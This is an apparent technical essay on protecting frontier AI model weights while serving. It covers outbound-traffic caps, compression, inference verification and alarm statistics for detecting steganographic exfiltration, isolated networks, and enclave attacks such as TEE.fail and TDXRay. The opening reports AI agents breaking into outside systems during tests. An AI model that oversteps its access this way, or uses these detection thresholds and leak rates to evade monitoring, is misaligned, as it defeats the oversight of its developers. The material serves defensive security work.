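Most of the hardening came before the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless presented the reassignment as news that followed them. Anthropic says weaknesses in its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, since the models were running in another company's test environment with internet access left open by mistake. The pauses in testing and training that followed are therefore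 a separate cost, which came more from containing Anthropic's own models than from keeping thieves out.

Anthropic has not disclosed the cost of the April effort or how that cost divides between research and serving. Dividing it would be difficult because the same account rules and identity checks often protect both. No published figure isolates the serving share of these costs at any frontier developer.

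### The pretraining delay

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

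*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. It is also replacing software from other companies with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. This leaves fewer outside suppliers for an attacker to compromise, but Anthropic's engineers will have to maintain the replacements.

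Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is harder to judge whether the delay set Anthropic back that much. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, where two commenters discussed the question without offering inside evidence. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models, in which case it could use the time and chips for later stages of training and lose little. The other replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence.

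Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Even if the delay is costly, people outside Anthropic would learn little from it about the price of secure serving, because the pause served both security and alignment and they can't tell how much time each required. The pause doesn't change the speed of existing models, so customers may notice it only if the next model arrives later, and they may have to wait in any case.

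### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI describes similar controls in less detail. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multifactor login, approval by several people and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reduced standing privileges, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and isolated risky research work more strictly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not give a dollar figure. The delays included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release, and many research workloads were still on hold in mid-August.

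OpenAI does publish one figure for computing capacity, an estimate that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is far more than ordinary server logs should need, because detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems for investigation. The estimate covers training and evaluation, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that these research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models. The 20% should therefore not be read as an overhead on customers' requests.

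The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's scale, for models with particular dangerous capabilities. These levels are targets, and they don't show which controls Google has installed or what it spends on them. Anthropic requires its hosting partners, including Google, to apply controls that protect Claude's weights, but these requirements don't cover the weights of Google's own Gemini models.

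## Limiting what can leave the serving network

An intruder who gets past the access controls still has to move the weights out of the serving network. The company can't block all outbound traffic, because that traffic includes customers' answers, but it can limit where data goes and how fast.

### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Many servers can open a connection to any address on the internet. Programs use this access to fetch updates or call outside tools, but a thief can use it to send out stolen data. Under default blocking, the operator lists the permitted destinations and a firewall drops every other connection. *Egress restrictions*, a documentation page from Baseten, which hosts models for other businesses, describes a typical version. A model on Baseten can normally reach any host through the two standard web ports. A customer who wants tighter control asks Baseten to enable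 the feature, then lists the allowed address ranges and domain names in a configuration file. Requests to any other destination fail. Anthropic made blocking the default on its clusters during its 2026 hardening effort.

Checking outgoing connections against a list of approved destinations takes almost no time, so the cost is mostly engineering work. Nobody knows every connection that a large system makes, and omitting a necessary one from the list can break part of the system. Entries can also be too broad. If the list allows a whole cloud storage service because the company keeps its logs there, an intruder can open an account with the same service and upload the weights to it. The gateway that delivers answers is a bigger gap, since it has to send data to anyone with an account.

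### Capping the rate

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the network per second, wherever it is going. The time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the permitted rate:

*t* = *S* / *r*

Here *S* is the size in bits and *r* is the rate in bits per second. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, which gives these times if the thief can use the whole allowance:

| Permitted outbound rate | Time to copy two terabytes |
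|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | about 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | about 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

Security staff can do little about a theft that takes 27 minutes, but they have a fair chance of stopping one that takes weeks. Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with ASL-3 in May 2025. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, and Anthropic's systems can then block the traffic. Over time, Anthropic expects to lower the limits until even an intruder who has compromised most of its systems would find it very hard to finish a theft before anyone noticed. It gives no figure for the limits, but reports that its engineers had to find out what data leaves its systems in order to set them, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

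The cap on outbound traffic can't be lower than the traffic customers pay for. Suppose a fleet sends one million tokens per second at four bytes each, or 32 megabits per second. At that rate, a two-terabyte model could leave in under six days. If sales grow tenfold, the cap must rise with them, and the same model could leave in under 14 hours. The protection therefore weakens as the business grows, unless the model's size grows equally fast.

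The operator also needs headroom above average demand. If the cap is exactly 32 megabits per second and demand runs a quarter above it for an hour, a backlog of 900 million tokens builds up, and new text takes fifteen minutes to leave the network. An operator who allows for peaks of three times the average has to set the cap at 96 megabits per second, which cuts the copying time to about 46 hours.

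Public estimates of real traffic are rough. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on LessWrong, assumes that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte. Under those assumptions, a cap that allowed normal traffic would, on its own, delay theft of the weights by about a day. One commenter estimated that by 2026 a single data centre sent out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day, and that a model's weights took up 1 to 10 terabytes. On those estimates, copying a model would take from under three hours to ten days.

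Another commenter pointed out that a thief who filled the link would crowd out every customer, and somebody would surely notice if all requests failed for a day. A thief could therefore realistically use only the spare capacity plus whatever can pass as ordinary traffic. If a thief could use a tenth of the 32 megabits without staff noticing, the theft would take 58 days. The post's reply treats the cap as a backstop that turns a sudden theft into one lasting days, which leaves time for monitoring and response.

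The equipment itself is probably cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers devices that record a data centre's traffic so that an outsider who doesn't trust the owner can verify how the data centre is used. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost, compared with 0.2–1.5% for the much faster links inside. For a $10 billion site, that is less than $1 million for the outside links and $20–150 million for the internal ones. A tap doesn't enforce a cap on traffic, but it has to handle the same traffic as a device that does.

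### Sending fewer bits

An operator can lower the cap without turning customers away if it sends each answer in fewer bits. Ryan Greenblatt described a way to do this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). An inner data centre holds the valuable model, and an outer one deals with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The inner centre uses the weaker model's predictions to compress each answer, and the outer centre uses the same predictions to restore it.

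The technique, arithmetic coding, gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token to which the weaker model assigned probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The better the weaker model imitates the stronger one, the less data has to leave the network.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far compression can go. The table applies the paper's compression ratios, and the figure it cites for the common program gzip, to the fleet of one million tokens per second.

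| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Time for two terabytes to leave at the reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5.8 days |
| gzip | about 0.33 | 18 days |
| Arithmetic coding with a general model | 0.18 | 32 days |
| The same, with small add-ons trained on each subject | 0.09 | 64 days |
| Asking the model to shorten its answer, then coding it | about 0.03 | 193 days |

The ratios come from different kinds of text. The two in the middle rows are for real chatbot conversations, and the last is for mathematics and programming problems. Shortening also changes what the customer receives, which may be acceptable for an explanation but not for a contract clause.

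The same research included a version of Twenty Questions, in which a small model drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the network. This fixed 23–72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder tests. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from the small model reconsidering its work, since it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. According to the LessWrong post, the method isn't ready for production.

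Compression uses computing power, because the weaker model must process every token once on each side of the link. It can also delay answers. Greenblatt suggests sending text in groups of about ten tokens to limit the overhead of each message. At 40 milliseconds per token, the customer would see the first words more than a third of a second later. A simpler way to reduce outgoing data is to keep text that customers never see, such as a model's intermediate reasoning, inside the inner site.

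Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how much time this saves and recommends limiting transfers inside the network as well as uploads. If a thief accepts some loss of quality and can reduce two terabytes to half a terabyte, all the times in these tables fall by three quarters. Greenblatt proposes regularly reordering the model's internal parts in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. Pieces stolen before and after a reordering would not fit together unless the thief worked out the new order.

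Greenblatt gave the whole approach about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing all theft that didn't involve physically entering the data centre, and about a 60% chance of being a useful obstacle. These estimates rested partly on a guess that a company's best model would output at most a few thousand times its own size in data over its lifetime. Given the traffic since then, that guess looks optimistic for popular services. The LessWrong commenter's figures imply that Google's models were producing about 200 terabytes of text a month by July 2025, a hundred times the size of a two-terabyte model, although that total covers all of its models rather than one.

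Greenblatt also pointed out that a cap on outgoing data does not stop an intruder who controls the data centre from running the model there without supervision.

### Many sites and many copies

Spreading the service over several sites lets each one have a lower cap. If ten sites share the million tokens per second equally, each needs only 3.2 megabits per second, and copying the model from one of them takes 58 days. This slows an intruder who has broken into one site, but an intruder who controls all ten can copy a different tenth of the model from each and finish in under six days, as before. The sites usually run the same software, so a single flaw may well give an intruder access to all of them.

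Serving a model from more sites also means delivering more copies of it. Each new Claude model has to reach Anthropic's own platform and those of its three cloud partners, which *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) lists. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an extension to customers' own premises. If the weights themselves go there, the developer will depend on the customer to enforce any limit on what can leave.

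A serving site can receive new models over a fast inbound link while its outbound link stays capped. The site that sends the copies is harder to cap, because at 32 megabits per second it would need almost two months to send a two-terabyte model to ten sites one after another. The company must either open a faster channel for each release, which a thief might also use, or carry the weights on encrypted drives. A fast channel is safer if it opens only after two people approve it, accepts only encrypted weights and leads only to listed sites. Even then, its security depends on the approval process working every time, while a slow cable limits a thief without anyone having to act.

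### Checking that the model wrote the answer

A cap limits the volume of data but does not check what the data contains. An intruder who controls the serving software can hide the weights in answers that read normally, while an accomplice collects those answers through an ordinary account. In this technique, called steganography, "large" could stand for 0 and "big" for 1 wherever either word would fit.

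Inference verification checks that an answer really came from a given set of weights and that nobody altered it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. The gateway logs each prompt and answer together with the seed, the number that determines the random choice of each token.
2. A separate verification server selects some of the logged answers at random, so that the intruder can't predict which ones it will check.
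3. The server runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and repeats each random choice with the same seed.
4. It flags tokens that differ from the ones it expected.

If the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, any difference would reveal tampering. But chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the number of requests in the batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. A careful intruder can hide data only at those positions.

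The paper tests four open models of 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 real chat prompts. On the largest, its detector cut the information an intruder could leak unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would slow a theft more than two-hundredfold. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The rate of false alarms is below 1% according to the abstract and 0.01% according to the main text. The difference matters for a service that handles hundreds of millions of answers a day.

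### When to raise the alarm

Harmless mismatches are common enough that a single one proves little, so the operator needs a rule for combining weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and *λ* sets how much each answer changes the score. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. On harmless traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If 40% of a compromised server's answers contain suspicious mismatches,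 the score typically passes 200 after about twenty answers.

The real monitor keeps seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch, and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance that harmless traffic triggers the alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while prompts and software resemble those used to calibrate the monitor, so an operator may have to recalibrate it after a software update.

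The researchers tested two kinds of attacker on streams of 250 answers. The weaker one didn't know the seed, and the monitor caught it in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. The stronger one knew the seed and altered tokens only where two were nearly tied. The results for its fastest setting varied greatly between models:

| Model | Harmless answers with at least one mismatch | Bits leaked per token | Streams in which the monitor caught the leak |
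|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor performed poorly on the last two models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. They also tested the earlier detector from Rinberg and colleagues, using a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token the detector classed as dangerous. Against the weaker attacker, this raised alarms on all the harmless streams and none of the attacks. Rinberg and colleagues had let the operator choose the alarm rule, so this test counts against the simple rule more than against their estimate of the leak.

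The remaining leak matters more for larger fleets. At 0.05 bits per token, the fleet producing one million tokens per second leaks 50,000 bits per second, so leaking two terabytes would take about ten years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a much larger case, in which 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second and leak 0.1 bits per token. The total is 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, because the attacker would have to control every answer from a fully loaded cluster and collect them all. If an accomplice had to buy the answers, two terabytes at 0.05 bits per token would require 320 trillion tokens, which would cost $3.2 billion at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. Small secrets are much easier to steal, since a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about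 ten 500-token answers at the same leak rate.

Removing the harmless mismatches would close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that if the hardware, software and weights are known, recording the batch size at each step makes the output exactly predictable, so verification becomes pass or fail. The record is one whole number per step, which the paper calls "negligible overhead". In its experiments, the method predicted outputs across four types of Nvidia chip. A company such as Anthropic, which also uses Amazon's and Google's chips, would need the method to work on those too.

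### What checking costs and assumes

Checking an answer takes less computing power than writing it. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens together, as in prefill, and skip token-by-token decode. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that decode uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than prefill. If a check costs a quarter as much as the original answer, checking 1% of traffic adds 0.25% to the computing bill, and checking everything adds 25%.

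Checking a small sample of messages can be enough to detect stolen data. Suppose a service sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages, or 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data, checking 0.02% of all messages will turn up about 1,000 of those a day. Running the verifier on separate machines can avoid slowing customers' answers, unless the company holds each answer until it passes.

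Keeping the verification machines trustworthy may cost more than the machines themselves. The scheme assumes that the intruder hasn't also taken over the verification server or altered the logs, and can't send data by other means, such as the timing of messages. An operator may therefore need a second set of serving software with its own staff and access rules. The verifier also needs customers' prompts and answers, but some of Anthropic's business customers have an arrangement under which the company retains none of their data. Anthropic would have to check their traffic before deleting it or leave it unchecked, and an intruder who learned which customers were exempt would use their answers to carry data out.

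In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on production inference, not just test models, and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It hasn't published the prototype's error rate, its cost, or the share of traffic it checks. Anthropic previously called the project "provable inference" but dropped the name because it suggested too narrow an approach.

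While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic. In such a scheme, the machine that produces the tokens attaches a cryptographic signature, which later services can check to detect whether anything in between changed a token. Anthropic says this has already caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. Signing can't expose a compromised serving machine, which would sign the altered tokens, so it complements the replay check rather than replacing it. Signing probably adds little overhead. If one signature covers all forty tokens in a 40-millisecond step and takes 50 microseconds to make and check, it adds about 0.1% to the step's duration, and less if the chips don't have to wait for it.

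These checks also help protect the integrity of answers. Rinberg and colleagues note that a system for detecting tampering will also flag bugs. A closely related method could detect within 300 tokens whether a server was running a cheaper, less precise version of a model. Such a check might have found Anthropic's August 2025 faults sooner, at least those that changed how the servers computed or chose tokens.

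### Cutting the network off

The strictest limit is to have no outside connection at all. The March 2026 first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) describes such a network. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, brings together AI companies, data centre operators and security specialists. It wants American AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

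The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, is where researchers work. It may span several buildings, but it has no connection to any external network. Traffic between buildings passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which contain the machines that need direct access to the weights, including those used for inference. Each enclave must be in a single facility. It runs only signed and approved software and can't connect directly to another enclave.

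Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder controls all the software inside. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its answers or by sending out only summarised results. It says operators should base the rate on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, but lists the specific thresholds as an open question. The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs, which may not hold for a popular service.

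Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is practical for an occasional release, since a courier who takes eight hours to deliver two terabytes matches a link of more than 500 megabits per second. Training spread over several sites is harder, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under this rule.

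Anthropic doubted isolated networks in May 2026 and planned isolated inference in October, but its position may have changed less than this suggests. The doubts came from initial discussions, and Anthropic postponed its prototype deadline from May to the end of September. When it reported on the prototype in October, it had also looked into which systems would take longest to adapt to running without outside connections, listed the controls it would need and begun installing them. It didn't withdraw its earlier doubts or say whether "isolated" meant no outside connection at all. A network with one tightly limited link would be much easier to build.

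### What isolation would mean for customers

A network that meets the draft standard can't serve the public, because outsiders can't reach any part of it. The standard is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The company could keep its strongest model inside the network and sell access to a weaker one from ordinary data centres. The revenue it would lose by not selling access to the stronger model could easily exceed the cost of the buildings.

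Isolated inference is more practical when it serves a few known customers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small government-backed pilot sites that would run models but not pretrain them. These sites could handle sensitive work for government clients. Full-scale sites would need tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo considers them unlikely without government support.

For a service open to the public, the nearest equivalent is Greenblatt's inner data centre, which has a single narrow link to the machines that deal with customers. Only prompts and compressed answers may cross that link. This design falls short of the SL5 draft because text from outsiders still reaches the machines that hold the weights, but it would force a thief to work slowly through a channel that the company can measure and check.

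Even this weaker form could be expensive in ways that public figures don't yet show. Isolated sites can't easily share capacity. If a shared fleet needs 10% more chips than its average load requires and separate sites need 25% more, separation increases the number of chips by about 14%. Engineers who can't log in remotely have to travel to the site or keep staff there, and outages may last longer. Software updates arrive later, including the security patches that an isolated site still needs against malicious prompts. Anthropic's prototype should have produced some evidence on lost productivity, but the cost per token of serving customers this way will depend at least as much on how heavily the isolated machines are used.

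## Encrypting the model and customers' data during computation

Limits on outgoing data do little against the people who operate the machines, who may work for the cloud company if the hardware is rented. Someone with control of a server can read the weights and customers' text in its memory and carry a copy out of the building. Confidential computing uses features of the processor and the accelerator to hide the contents of memory from the operator, inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. In the tests described below, this protection reduced throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half. For a large model on several accelerators, the smallest losses were 1.5% to 3%.

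### Starting a protected machine

Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can normally read all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that prevent this by encrypting a protected virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the server's own operating system never receive. They also switch off debugging tools that could reveal what the virtual machine is doing.

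The accelerator needs a protected mode too, since the model runs there. Nvidia introduced one with its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the later Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300). According to the technical blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, firmware clears the chip's memory at start-up and sets up a hardware firewall before opening the link to the processor. Data in the accelerator's own memory stays unencrypted, which lets the chip calculate at full speed. Nvidia considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the chip.

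The owner of the weights needs evidence that the protection is on before handing over any secrets, and attestation provides it. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the machine's software, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the software does, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The accelerator signs a similar report with a key that Nvidia builds into each chip at the factory. Nvidia's attestation service compares both reports with a list of known good values, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Each request for a report contains a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old report.

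Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out how the weights then reach the machine:

1. The cloud company's software copies the encrypted weights into the enclave, which can't read them yet.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation report.
3. A key server checks the report. If it approves the hardware and software, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
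4. The enclave recovers the decryption key with its private key, which never leaves it, and unlocks the weights.

The key server must finish its check before it sends anything. An operator who loads the model first and checks afterwards may already have exposed the weights on an unprotected machine. The check typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow individual requests.

Customers can protect their prompts in much the same way. The customer's software checks the enclave's attestation report and encrypts the prompt so that only that enclave can decrypt it. The provider's gateway, which normally decrypts requests, then forwards text that it can't read. Any program that has to read prompts, such as a safety filter, must run inside an enclave as well.

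### Moving data between chips

A protected virtual machine blocks other devices, including the accelerator, from accessing its memory. To send data to the accelerator, software encrypts it and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator then copies the data and decrypts it. Answers return the same way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains that the two sides agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive their encryption keys from it. Commands to the accelerator also need protection on this link.

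Encrypted transfers through the bounce buffer are slow. *GPU Confidential Computing* cites Nvidia's figure of roughly 4 gigabytes per second on the H100, compared with about 64 over the ordinary link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 on the newer B200. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a replacement for the bounce buffer that gives the accelerator direct access to the protected machine over an encrypted link. The processor, the accelerator and any switch between them must all support it, and the system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not.

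Large models also send data between GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Blackwell chips can encrypt this traffic. On eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers, however, Nvidia offers a protected mode that leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, which it says improves performance. Eight-GPU results from the two generations may therefore come from systems with different levels of protection.

Some accelerators have no protected mode of their own. A provider can attach such a chip to the processor's enclave and block other programs from accessing it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this "is not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Anthropic serves Claude on three makes of chip and would need a secure design for each. The accelerator benchmarks discussed below all used Nvidia chips.

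### What the operator can still see and do

If everything works as designed, neither the cloud company's administrators nor anyone who has taken over the hypervisor can read the weights, prompts, answers or KV cache. In arrangements such as Bedrock, where the developer has to trust AWS with its model, the developer could instead hand over encrypted weights and release the key only to software it had approved.

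The operator still controls everything around the enclave, so it can switch the machine off and see when messages arrive and how long they are. An enclave also doesn't stop a malicious prompt from taking over the serving software inside it. If this happens, the hardware hides the intruder's activity from monitoring tools on the host. A provider that uses enclaves therefore still needs to limit outgoing data.

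Attestation identifies the program that is running but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the developer wrote it, customers must trust that it contains no hidden function that copies their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend sharing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the code separately and check that it gets an identical file. Attestation also complicates maintenance. Every update, including an urgent security patch, changes the program's hash, so the provider has to approve the new version on the key server before any machine can load weights with it.

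The key server is an attractive target. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. A key server on the developer's own hardware avoids this risk but is difficult to build correctly. At SL4 and SL5, RAND expects the key to be generated inside the enclave and never leave it. That is awkward on some current systems because an enclave may have no permanent storage for a key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline until a machine needs to load the weights, which could delay recovery from a crash.

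Encryption can also make the strict cap on outbound data less effective. Because encrypted weights are useless without the key, a provider may keep them in ordinary cloud storage, which has weaker protection and is outside the capped network. An intruder who copied them from there would then need to smuggle only a 256-bit key past the cap.

### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' replies

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated the protection on current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They put a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. These processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and Chuang and colleagues used such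 patterns to work out secret keys.

An Intel machine uses one of those keys to certify that its attestation reports are genuine. With that key, the researchers could sign reports for computers that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own and ran GPU work without protection when it was supposed to be confidential. A dishonest operator could use the same method to get a key server to release a model's decryption key.

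Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, although the attacker must also control the core of the operating system. That is a serious obstacle for a passing technician but not for the company that owns the server. An earlier physical attack, Battering RAM, also used a device at the memory slot. The device made several memory addresses point to the same physical location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to deterministic encryption, which only a change to the processor hardware can fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says updating the processor's internal software can't solve the problem on existing chips.

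The manufacturers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix, a position AMD had already taken on another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

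Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a guarded data centre, where an outsider would struggle to reach a memory slot. It is much less helpful to customers who don't want to trust the data centre's owner. Chuang and colleagues point out that the manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers use enclaves to avoid relying on the operator. The attack supports Habryka's argument that people with unlimited physical access tend to defeat such protections, although the researchers tested Intel and AMD processors, not Amazon's Nitro system. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, and a processor can't meet that condition on its own if its manufacturer excludes them.

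A provider can reduce the risk by having its key server accept only listed processors known to be in secure buildings, rather than any genuine Intel processor. Alternatively, the server can require proof of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks. A frontier developer with a fixed fleet should find it fairly easy to keep a list of approved processors, though the protection still depends on the guards at the building.

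### Attacks by software on the host

A malicious operator may be able to read customers' prompts without opening the server. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from protected Intel machines using only software on the host. Their attack, TDXRay, exploits the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and the host can see which parts of memory it accesses, but not what they contain. Since the table's layout is predictable, the sequence of lookups reveals the text. *OTRO* (2026) reports over 90% similarity between the reconstructed and original prompts. The GPU's protected mode doesn't prevent the attack, because the processor tokenizes the text before the GPU receives anything.

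*TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's response that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD classes the techniques as known and outside the scope of its protection, and also advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Both responses leave the defense to whoever writes the serving software. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses look the same for any text. They consider the slowdown acceptable because running the model still takes far longer than splitting the text into tokens.

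Researchers have also found more conventional flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the processors derive their attestation keys. Tom's Hardware reports on another attack, Fabricked, in which a cloud company's start-up firmware skips a step that should lock the processor's memory routing. The host can then read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Manufacturers repair some of these flaws. *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes AMD's mitigations for one that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected machine's data. A key server should therefore also check how recent a machine's firmware is and refuse processors with flaws that nobody can patch.

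Even with these limits, encryption during computation prevents an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor from simply reading the weights from memory. The intruder must instead find a working attack on the processor or a flaw in the serving software. This protection is weakest against the owner of the building.

### What the benchmarks found

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides the earliest widely cited figure, a performance loss below 7% for most typical requests, based on running three models with the protection on and off. Several of the researchers worked at Phala Network, which makes software for confidential machines, and the grants came from the computing network io.net and the IOG Foundation. Losses reached 8.9% for the smallest model on an H200. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, lost almost nothing on an H100, but it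 produced only about 2.5 tokens a second for a single user, so a few milliseconds of extra work would hardly show. For the two smaller models, time to first token rose by 18–26%, which was only 5 to 11 milliseconds.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found similar losses of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. They also ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights entirely on Intel CPUs, where protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and raised latency by less than 20%. They argue that using CPUs alone can be cheaper or more secure in some cases. A frontier model would probably run too slowly that way, though.

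Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on an H100 rented from Google Cloud and found that protection reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected rate instead of the unprotected one. The larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests with protection and at about 40 without it. Time to first token rose by 22–28%, probably more because of queues than encryption. The paper labels these times in seconds, and if that is right, requests to the smaller model waited more than four minutes even without protection. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

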